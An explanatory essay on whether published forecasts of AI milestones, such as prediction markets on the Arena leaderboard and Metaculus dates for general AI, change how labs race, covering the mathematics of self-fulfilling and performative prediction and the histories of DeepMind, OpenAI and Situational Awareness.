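# Do public forecasts of AI milestones change how labs race toward them?

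## What is forecast, who publishes it, and how a lab could respond

Forecasts about artificial intelligence give dates and probabilities for things AI systems may do, such as reaching a certain score on a test, proving a named theorem or matching a professional programmer. Forecasting websites, betting markets, research groups and AI companies publish them. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but people at Google and its competitors can act on a forecast that Google will have the best AI model in December. Social scientists call a forecast *performative* if publishing it changes the chance or the date of what it predicts. Whether forecasts of AI progress are performative, and in which direction, is disputed, and there is little direct evidence.

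The companies that train the most capable AI models are usually called labs. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and xAI (Grok). A *milestone* is a stated AI achievement that people can judge as reached or not. A *public forecast* is a published probability or date for a milestone. A *target* is a milestone that a lab has decided to work toward, with or without a date. "AI will write most software by 2027" could be a forecast or a target, depending on who says it and whether they then assign staff to it.

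### How a milestone becomes a forecast

Two companies, Polymarket and Kalshi, run prediction markets on which company has the best AI model. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. "Best" is too open to dispute to define a milestone by itself, so Polymarket and Kalshi specify a leaderboard, a time to check it and a way to break ties.

The leaderboard belongs to Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the voter did not know which models were competing. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry, which is related to the Elo ratings used in chess, turns the votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale,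 a model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win a share of their contests equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The gaps at the top can be tiny. On November 24, 2026, three Google models led the text ranking: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539 points, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Under the formula, Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon equals about 51.6 wins in 100. Labs still care about the ranking. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that visitors had submitted more than 10 million votes and that labs and other businesses pay Arena for detailed analysis of how their models perform.

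The *resolution rule* is the written test that decides whether a forecast came true. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* resolves to the company whose model ranks highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on December 31, with "style control" off. Style control corrects for the way an answer's length and formatting sway voters. The market breaks ties by Arena score, down to the unrounded digits, and then by alphabetical order of company names. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract names a particular model instead of a company, uses the ranking at 10 a.m., and breaks ties by score, then number of votes, then earlier release.

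This detail changes who wins. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket while all three of Kalshi's listed contracts paid nothing, because Kalshi had not listed the model that came first. Another Kalshi contract, *TOPAI*, resolves yes if a company holds sole first place on *any* day before a deadline, so a lab could reach that milestone in August and still lose every year-end market.

A contract's price can be read as a rough estimate of the probability that it will pay out. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), a filing with the US regulator for a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's Arena scores, sets a payout of $1 and allows prices from 1 to 99 cents. Suppose a contract on Google costs 70 cents and a trader thinks Google has an 80% chance. She expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents, so she buys. Buying pushes the price up, selling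 by doubters pushes it down, and the estimate is the price at which the two balance.

Market prices are only rough estimates of probability, partly because buyers and sellers rarely quote the same price. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a "yes" on one range of values cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 amounts to selling "yes" at 62.7, and the site displayed 65.5%, the midpoint between the two "yes" prices. Fees and the cost of locking up money until a distant settlement date also distort prices. These effects matter little for a price like Google's 97.25% on Polymarket on November 24, but a good deal more for a thinly traded contract about 2030.

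### Who publishes forecasts, and who reads them

**Forecasting sites.** Metaculus, the best-known forecasting site for AI, has no trading. Its users enter probabilities or date ranges, the site combines them into a median that gives recent entries more weight, and each user earns a score once the answer is known. The site compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. In a snapshot from 2026, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of September 3, 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that passes a set list of tests. The median for general AI, which must pass a more demanding list, was November 8, 2030. Forecasters mostly work from public information such as papers, test scores and product releases. Their known readers include the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has received disease forecasts from Metaculus, but an agency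 receiving forecasts is very different from a lab changing its research plan.

Traders in **real-money markets** also see mostly public information, but labs can see more. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a lab may enter an unreleased model under a false name and privately receive its results once it has at least 1,000 votes. The lab can then have a good idea of its next ranking before traders do, which creates an opening for insider trading. The audience for these markets has grown quickly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes prediction markets going from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. Ordinary investors can now buy these contracts from a stockbroker. For example, Robinhood's *Best AI in Jan 2026* offered Gemini at 97 cents. Newspapers quote the odds as a guide to who is ahead.

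**Scenarios and reports.** *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a research group called the AI Futures Project, is a story with dated events in which AI systems take over the work of AI research. Unlike a price, a story can describe how one event leads to another. But it is harder to settle, and someone usually has to choose a specific milestone from it first. Diego Basch did so by betting $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post on *AI 2027* reports that the scenario's website had almost a million visitors within weeks and that team members gave a talk at OpenAI. The forecast therefore reached people inside a lab, but the talk doesn't show whether anyone there changed a plan because of it.

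Some forecasts come from lab leaders, who know things that outsiders can only guess at, such as how many chips are on order, how an unfinished training run is going, and what their best researchers are working on. They also have investors to impress and staff to recruit. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five of them, only one as a hit. The misses included a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Eleven predictions are far too few to show whether insiders forecast better or worse than outsiders, but the misses show that inside knowledge doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

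A lab also controls part of the outcome it predicts, so its statement may be a forecast or a target, and the two can sound identical to outsiders. When Amodei predicts how much code AI will write, he is forecasting the behavior of thousands of companies he doesn't run. A lab that announces it means to build a certain system by a certain month is stating a target, and it can assign people and computers to meet it.

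### What a lab could do about a forecast

If a lab's managers read a forecast and act on it, people who say the forecast "had an effect" might mean any of four different things. When they argue about this subject, they tend to switch from one meaning to another.

*Targeting* means shifting effort toward the measured milestone, whether or not the lab's general capability grows any faster. Suppose a lab wants first place on Arena on December 31. It moves twenty researchers for six weeks from long programming tasks to the style of chat answers, such as neater layout, friendlier openings, and whatever length voters seem to like. The markets settle with style control off, so these changes count. The new version ends up 15 points ahead of the old leader, which means winning about 52 votes in 100 against it, and takes first place at noon. The lab has reached the milestone without speeding up general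 progress, since the new version is no better at programming than before and, if anything, is six weeks behind where it would have been.

The lab might win the market without improving its model, by launching a finished one in December instead of January. Arena ranks only models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks.

Arena, formerly LMArena, has told its users that their votes have already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. Arena sells evaluations, so it has an incentive to say this. Even if the claim is true, it is evidence only of the leaderboard's influence, because a lab can try to win votes without looking at forecast odds.

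*Acceleration* is the stronger claim that a lab reaches some level of general capability earlier than it would have without the forecast. Moving staff to work on a test won't usually do that, but more chips, more researchers, or an earlier start on an expensive training run might. For example, a forecast could plausibly accelerate a lab if the company's board read that general AI was likely by 2030 and approved a data center a year ahead of schedule.

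A forecast about one lab can change what another lab does. Suppose the odds favor Google to hold first place in December, and Anthropic responds by cutting a month of testing so it can launch first. This is *hurry by rivals*. If Anthropic then takes first place, the forecast was wrong but still sped up the race, and anyone who judged its influence by its accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had little effect.

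A lab or a government might also respond to a near date for a dangerous capability by *slowing down*, either to wait or to spend the time on safety work. Labs do sometimes slow down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report in December that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and about AI improving itself. But a lab can have those concerns without being influenced by forecasts.

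### Why a match between forecast and outcome proves so little

Forecasters watch labs, so a forecast and a lab's plan may both follow from the same visible progress. If so, they will agree even if nobody at the lab has seen the forecast. Statisticians call the shared progress a common cause, and it complicates nearly all the evidence on whether forecasts change what labs do.

In markets on which company has the best AI model, the odds appear to move in response to model releases. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* describes how traders on Kalshi favored OpenAI when the market opened in November 2024, and how xAI rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of its Grok-3 model. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Meta's odds on Polymarket rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% in October 2026 after it released new models. The same report put Google's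 odds for the month at 70%, and Google won. That result need not mean that the market steered the labs, because traders could watch the leaderboard that would settle the bet.

Longer-range forecasts have the same problem. An earlier Metaculus snapshot put the median for weakly general AI at June 23, 2028, more than nine months later than the September 2027 date. Every lab could also see whatever test results and product launches persuaded those forecasters to expect it sooner. If a lab brought its plans forward in the same months, the two changes could have coincided without either causing the other.

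To measure the forecast's effect, we also need the *counterfactual date*, *T₀*, on which the lab would have reached the milestone if nobody had published the forecast. If *T₁* is the actual date, the effect is *T₀ − T₁*, which is positive if publication brought the milestone forward and negative if it caused a delay. The formula does not include the forecast date.

Suppose a site forecasts that a lab will reach a milestone in December 2027, and it does. If the lab would have got there in December anyway, the forecast did nothing, but if it would otherwise have taken until June 2028, the forecast brought the milestone forward by six months. The forecast looks equally accurate in both cases. A miss is no more informative, because a lab that arrives three months late, in March 2028, might have taken until September 2028 without the forecast. Nobody can observe *T₀*, the date the lab would have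 reached the milestone without the forecast, so people have to estimate it, for example from similar milestones that nobody forecast or from internal records of what the lab had planned before the forecast came out.

Because there is so little evidence about *T₀*, three views are possible. The first is that public forecasts speed labs up, because a published date gives staff, investors and competitors a target to meet or beat. The second is that forecasts only follow what labs do and don't affect when milestones arrive. The third is that forecasts slow the race, because a believable warning that a dangerous capability is near gives labs, governments and the public a reason to hold back and time to do so.

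## The mathematics of a forecast that changes its own outcome

Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before anyone forecast AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with statistics and economic theory alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that people act on a forecast if it has enough authority and reach, and their actions change the outcome. If a respected institute predicts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it. Morgenstern thought this problem affected every public prediction about society, but not predictions about nature.

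A wrong forecast can also make itself true. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined such a prophecy as a false belief that changes people's behavior in a way that makes the belief true. In his main example, a rumor spreads in 1932 that a healthy bank is insolvent, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Another example is closer to a race between labs. Two governments believe that war is inevitable, each stockpiles weapons in response to the other's moves, and the stockpiles help bring on the war. The investor George Soros later used the word "reflexivity" for similar loops in financial markets. Merton called the opposite, a prophecy that prevents what it predicts, a "suicidal prophecy", though most writers now call it self-defeating.

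### Why a public forecast can still be right

Morgenstern's critics answered him in 1954 by asking whether a forecaster could publish a number that would still be correct after everyone had reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied this question for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied it for election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog.

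Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *f* that a lab will reach some milestone this year. Let the response function *R*(*f*) be the actual probability once the lab and its rivals have read the forecast and reacted. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it equals the resulting probability, so that *f* = *R*(*f*). Mathematicians call such an *f* a fixed point of *R*.

A self-consistent forecast must exist if the resulting chance changes without jumps as the published forecast changes. A square graph shows why, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two numbers are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is self-consistent wherever the response curve meets that diagonal. The curve runs from the left side of the square to the right side. Unless it starts or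 ends at a corner on the diagonal, which would already give a self-consistent forecast, it starts above the diagonal and ends below it. A curve without jumps must therefore cross the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

At least one forecast will still come true after publication if people's response to forecasts is *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The response doesn't have to meet any other condition, so people can follow the forecast, defy it, or do some of each.

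But the proof doesn't help anyone find that forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast. If they believe it less, the response changes and so does the self-consistent forecast. Someone forecasting Google's next model would need to know how many of Google's managers look at forecasts, how much they trust them, and how they respond. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices, in which imperfect public forecasts kept the price from ever settling.

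Later economists disagreed about how much the 1954 result had settled. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. For AI, the function *R* is more useful than the existence proof, because the disagreement about how labs respond to forecasts is largely about the shape of *R*.

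### If the outcome drifts toward the forecast

The simplest response is a partial pull toward whatever the forecaster publishes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls it drift:

new chance = *a* × forecast + (1 − *a*) × original chance

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly people follow the forecast. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and a lab has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone this year if nobody publishes a forecast. If a website then publishes a forecast of 60%, the chance becomes 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.42, so the forecast is still 18 percentage points too high. The forecast raised the chance by 12 points, perhaps because the lab's managers became more optimistic and assigned more staff.

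If the website notices and publishes 42% instead, the chance falls to 34.8%. If it then publishes 34.8%, the chance falls to about 31.9%. Further corrections bring it closer to 30%, because a self-consistent forecast *f* must satisfy *f* = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × 0.30, and for any *a* below 1 the only solution is 0.30.

In the drift model, then, a forecast has an effect only if it is wrong. This result depends on the model's formula, though it may explain why people find it natural to think that an accurate forecast must have been harmless. Chan also describes a response called reversion, in which very confident forecasts push the chance back toward 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The pull toward 50% has a weight of 4 × (forecast − 0.5)², which is zero for a forecast of 50% and rises to 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. With an original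 chance of 30%, the self-consistent forecast is about 32.5%, so a forecast that is exactly right raises the chance by about 2.5 points.

### If a lab reacts only above a threshold

Managers often face yes-or-no decisions, which a model of gradual change describes poorly. Suppose a company's board will pay for a huge training run only if public forecasts put the chance of reaching the milestone at 50% or higher. The actual chance is 20% without the run and 80% with it.

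If forecasters publish 0.2, the board refuses the money and the chance is indeed 0.2, but if they publish 0.8, the board approves it and the chance is indeed 0.8. Two forecasters who understand the company perfectly could therefore publish numbers 60 percentage points apart and both be right. Since neither forecast is more accurate, whoever chooses between them in effect decides whether the board approves the money. A small difference in the starting estimate can determine which forecast is published. A forecaster who starts at 0.45 and corrects herself will end up at 0.2, while one who starts at 0.55 will end up at 0.8.

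Responses like this are likely when people copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" (depositors in a bank run, for example) and those who do the opposite "hermits" (such as drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic). He finds that in a group of trackers, a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have made a correct prediction in private. Labs would be trackers if each hurried mainly because it expected the others to hurry.

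The response could also run the other way. A forecast of 0.5 or more might alarm a government into restricting the work, while a lower forecast leaves the lab alone. The chance of reaching the milestone is then 0.8 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other, so no forecast can match the chance it produces. A forecaster who keeps correcting her forecast will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

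The 1954 theorem doesn't apply here because the response jumps. If the chance instead fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 as the forecast rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent, but the forecaster would still have trouble finding it by trial and error. If she published 0.51, the chance would become 0.44. If she then published 0.44, the chance would become 0.8, and her forecasts would again alternate between 0.2 and 0.8.

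### If the forecast is a date

Many AI forecasts give a date instead of a probability. Suppose labs would reach a milestone in 2032 if nobody published a forecast. They don't know this, and they plan on the assumption that it will come in 2034 (perhaps they underestimate their competitors). Suppose also that for each year by which a published forecast is earlier than 2034, they work harder and reach the milestone six months sooner:

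actual date = 2032 − 0.5 × (2034 − forecast)

A forecaster correctly works out that the labs are heading for 2032 and publishes that date. It is two years earlier than the labs had assumed, so they speed up and are now heading for 2031. She revises her forecast to 2031, and the labs speed up again, to mid-2030. As she keeps revising, her forecasts run 2032, 2031, 2030.5, 2030.25 and so on, and converge on 2030. A forecast of 2030 is exactly right, because the formula then gives 2032 − 0.5 × 4 = 2030.

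The final forecast has no error, but forecasting made the milestone arrive two years earlier, in 2030 (*T₁*) instead of the counterfactual 2032 (*T₀*). This happened even though the forecaster only kept her forecast up to date and nobody exaggerated or tried to influence the labs.

The outcome depends on *b*, the number that represents how labs respond to the forecast. It is 0.5 in the formula but can take other values. If *b* is 0, labs ignore the forecast. If *b* is negative, an early date makes them slow down, for example to do more safety work. The table gives the forecast that self-correction reaches in each case.

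| How labs respond to an early date | *b* | Settled forecast | Actual date | Effect of forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They speed up | 0.5 | 2030 | 2030 | 2 years earlier |
| They ignore it | 0 | 2032 | 2032 | None |
| They slow down | −0.5 | 2032.67 | 2032.67 | 8 months later |

These are simple versions of the three views about AI forecasts, and the settled forecast is perfectly accurate in all of them. A good record therefore can't show whether a forecaster had any influence.

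Merton wrote that a prophet whose prophecy made itself true will point to events as proof of having been right all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition, requiring that those involved think their belief followed reality when it helped to create it. The mistake is reasonable because beliefs often do just follow reality. Some banks, for example, fail because they were insolvent. Biggs's test is to ask whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which is the same as asking about *T₀*. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, observes that a forecaster who shapes outcomes to match her forecasts can look as if she has no influence and is merely very good at predicting.

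The size of the effect also depends on what labs would have believed anyway. In this model, the milestone moves forward by *b* / (1 − *b*) times the gap between the date labs would have assumed and *T₀*. In the example, that is 1 × 2 years. If labs had already assumed 2032, an honest forecast of 2032 would have changed nothing, however seriously they took it. So if labs know their own prospects better than outside forecasters do, honest outside forecasts should have small effects, at least through this route.

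The formula can't hold for every value of *b*. With *b* = 0.8, the milestone would move eight years earlier, to 2024, which has already passed. At some point, working harder stops helping because a lab has to wait for chips or data center construction.

In principle, a series of forecasts can reveal how strong the response is. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that three successive forecasts are enough when each outcome depends linearly on the last forecast. The strength of the response, *b*, is the second change divided by the first. The forecasts above moved by −1 year and then by −0.5 years, so *b* is 0.5, and a forecaster who worked this out could skip the remaining steps and publish 2030.

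Hardt shows that the ratio measures the response only if nothing else changes between forecasts. When Metaculus forecasters bring a date forward, the revision looks the same whether they are responding to a new test result or to labs speeding up. Even with a correct value of *b*, calculating *T₀* would also require knowing what the labs would have assumed if nobody had published a forecast.

### Performative risk, stability and optimality

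Perdomo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning, where forecasts usually come from a model that makes predictions about many people. In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank then charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

They write *θ* for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the pattern of data that appears once people act on the model's predictions. The loss *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) measures the model's error on a case *Z*. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that result from using it:

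PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data that test them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. Stability is the machine-learning version of self-consistency, because retraining a stable model on that data gives you the same model back.

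A stable forecast isn't always optimal, as the drift example shows. The original chance was 30%, *a* was 0.4, and only a forecast of 30% was stable. Suppose the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between her forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the lab reaches the milestone and 0 if it doesn't. If she publishes 30%, her expected loss is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If she publishes 0%, the chance drops to 18% and her expected loss drops to 0.18.

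A forecast of 0 scores best here, even though it is wrong and the milestone still has an 18% chance, because publishing it makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, which means changing conditions to make them more predictable, and distinguish it from *learning*, which means predicting well under current conditions. Chan proves that standard scoring rules can reward forecasters for steering. A forecaster who wants a good score could have a reason to discourage a lab that is likely to fail, or to encourage one that is likely to succeed.

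In practice, companies usually deal with changing data by retraining: they use a model, collect new data, fit the model again and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process reaches a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- The loss is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward by at least some amount *γ* everywhere, so there is one clear best fit.
- The loss is *smooth*, so its slope changes at a rate of at most *β* as the settings or the data change.
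- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the settings move by one unit, the data move by at most *ε*, and *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*.

They measure movement in the data by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of soil. Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If any one of them fails, retraining may never converge.

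For a forecast of a single number with squared loss, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the requirement is that the outcome moves less than the forecast does. In the dates model the outcome moves half as far, so the remaining gap halves with each new forecast. In the threshold models a tiny change in the forecast can move the chance by 60 percentage points, so no finite *ε* exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

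Hardt shows that retraining can also settle when outcomes respond strongly to forecasts, if the forecaster adds a penalty for large predictions. If outcomes move 1.5 times as far as forecasts in the same direction, ordinary retraining moves further and further from the stable point. A penalty that halves every new prediction reduces the feedback from 1.5 to 0.75, so the process settles. However, the penalty makes the forecasts less accurate, because each settled prediction is only half the outcome that follows it.

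### Calibrated forecasts and useful ones

Perdomo's 2025 paper answers Morgenstern more generally. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Perdomo proves that an efficient procedure can always produce calibrated forecasts, however people respond to them, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in the response. The procedure runs for many rounds, adjusting each forecast based on earlier errors, and then randomly picks one of the forecasting rules it has used.

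In the reversed threshold model, no single number is self-consistent, but a forecaster can still be calibrated by choosing at random. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 0.499 or 0.5. The chance of the event is then 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so over many rounds it happens about half the time. Her forecasts also average almost exactly 0.5, so anyone who treats 0.499 and 0.5 as practically the same forecast will find that she is calibrated.

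But a calibrated forecast can be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster can be calibrated by randomly publishing either 50% or a number just above it. Her expected squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If she published 0% instead, the chance would be 1% and her expected squared error would fall to 0.01.

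Whether publishing 0% would be better depends on the event. If it is a dangerous AI capability, most people would be glad to see its chance drop to 1%. If it is a cure for a disease, they would prefer the forecaster to publish 100%, which would be just as accurate and would make the cure 99% likely. Calibration and squared error measure only how well forecasts match outcomes, not whether people want those outcomes.

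### Where the theory fits AI labs badly

The machine-learning results suit organizations that make many similar predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff give those patients extra care, which keeps some of them from returning. Another predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from them, which can cause the deaths it predicted. A hospital treats new patients every day, so in principle it can learn how its predictions change patients' outcomes.

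AI milestones are mostly one-off events. A lab can be the first to prove a particular theorem only once, and nobody can rerun the year with a different forecast. Perdomo's guarantee depends on repetition because the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled are far too few. Randomizing between two forecasts also makes little sense for an event that happens once, because the forecaster's errors can't average out.

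The basic theory assumes repeated samples from a fixed response. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model, used at two different times, produce the same pattern of data. Prediction markets about which company has the best AI model settle every month, so an analyst could collect dozens of results in a few years. But a 70% forecast for Google this December and another next December would reach companies with different staff, computers and products, and people might have learned in the meantime to trust the markets more or less.

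Also, only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a single board's decision about a data center could move a milestone by months. The smooth curve in the 1954 drawing is plausible when thousands of people each react a little, because their separate decisions add up to a gradual change. Palacio-Vera's model likewise assumes so many people that no individual's action noticeably affects the group. With so few companies, a lab's response to forecasts may look more like the threshold than the drift, and in that case there could be several self-consistent forecasts, or none.

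Unlike the hospital's patients, labs can also influence the forecasts. They publish their own dates, hold private test results that would change the odds, and can anticipate how forecasters will react to an announcement. A lab reads many forecasts at once, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed a single public prediction that everyone saw. If one site's forecast is 2027 and another's is 2030, a manager who wants a bigger budget can quote whichever date helps her case.

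## The view that public forecasts pull labs forward

A forecast can persuade someone to start a new lab, as well as make an existing one work harder. People who think that forecasts speed up AI argue mainly from the early history of OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google). Some of the labs' founders were reading predictions of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), long before anyone knew how to build it.

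On this view, when somebody publishes a serious prediction of AGI, other people can discuss AGI with less embarrassment. If the predicted date falls within readers' working lives, they can see AGI as a career rather than a distant possibility. A few readers become researchers or found companies, and investors who take the same predictions seriously fund them. Once there are two companies, each has a reason to hurry, because a company that believes AGI is coming anyway will expect a delay to give its competitor the lead.

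Sam Altman gave the best-known statement of this view on February 3, 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer who has warned for some two decades that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside mainstream opinion, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

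### What Shane Legg took from Ray Kurzweil

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, has described in more detail how a forecast affected him. Around 2001, while working as a software engineer, he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he came to believe its claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

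Legg reasoned from these trends that as computers and data became more plentiful, an algorithm that could use them would become more valuable, so more people would look for one. Each better algorithm would make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He worked out that in the 2020s researchers should be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

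TIME reports that Legg took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, where he began a PhD on machine intelligence in 2003. At the end of 2009, before DeepMind existed, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, his most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

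One reader of that post objected that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, strongly disagreed with these estimates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, even though he hoped it was further away than he had estimated.

Legg's comments also show how disreputable the subject was. He wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that other academics would label them cranks. At DeepMind he used his forecast to choose staff. He told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might bring, to "see how they react to it". A lot of people found such talk "completely bonkers", he said, and he wanted people who could think beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating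 officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's employees, belonged to an AGI discussion group that Legg had started.

This is the best evidence that a forecast pulled a lab forward. One person read a book, adopted its reasoning, predicted a date for AGI, retrained, helped found a leading lab, and screened its recruits by how they reacted to that date.

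### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s, the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a similar process in other technologies. Their work helped found a field called the sociology of expectations. In their account, researchers start by saying what a technology could do, partly to win money and attention. If funders and colleagues accept this promise, they put it on their agendas, set aside budgets and form plans that depend on it. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only said was possible, and people elsewhere have to explain why they aren't working on it too.

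The standard example is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chipmakers came to plan around a version of this trend because each expected its competitors to keep up. So the exponential growth that impressed Legg in Kurzweil's book came partly from chipmakers working to meet an earlier forecast.

A similar change took place between DeepMind's founding and OpenAI's. In 2010 DeepMind was a small London company promising AGI to a few investors. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 as a "countervailing force" to Google, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. By then Google owned DeepMind, and the founders didn't want one company to control AGI. They would have had little reason to act if they had thought AGI was two centuries away, so they must have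 thought it might come fairly soon, though they didn't have to agree on a year.

But researchers may fail to meet such a requirement. Herbert Simon, whose work on election forecasts helped establish that public predictions can come true, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Researchers had made many promises of that kind, and when their programs fell short in the 1970s, governments cut the funding. The sociology of expectations explains why a promise makes people work harder, but not whether the work will succeed. If an early date passes without result, the field may end up with less funding than it would have had after a more modest forecast.

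### *Situational Awareness* and the call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He gave readers a date and told them what to do about it, whereas Kurzweil had left his readers to decide that for themselves.

He made his forecast by extrapolating from recent progress. He estimated that spending on bigger computers was multiplying the computing power behind the best models by about the square root of ten each year, and that better algorithms were worth about as much again. Combined, these gave a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 in four years. He added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it work on a task for longer. By his comparison, these three sources had taken OpenAI's models from the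 level of a preschooler to a clever high-school student between 2019 and 2023. He thought another jump of the same size would produce models able to do the work of AI researchers, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner then argued that whichever country led in AI at that point would have a decisive military advantage, that China could take the lead by stealing the labs' work, and that the US government would end up running a national AGI project, much as it had run the project to build the atomic bomb. The urgency of all this depends on the date. If AGI were due in 2060, a government could wait for more evidence and negotiate in the meantime, but if it is due in three years, a pause of one year uses up a third of the time. (The later scenario *AI 2027* has similar dates, but presents the race as a disaster.)

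People well outside the AI industry read the essays. Ivanka Trump recommended them publicly in September 2024, and Aschenbrenner raised money for an investment fund based on the same outlook. Some people who worry about AI risk complained that he was encouraging an arms race.

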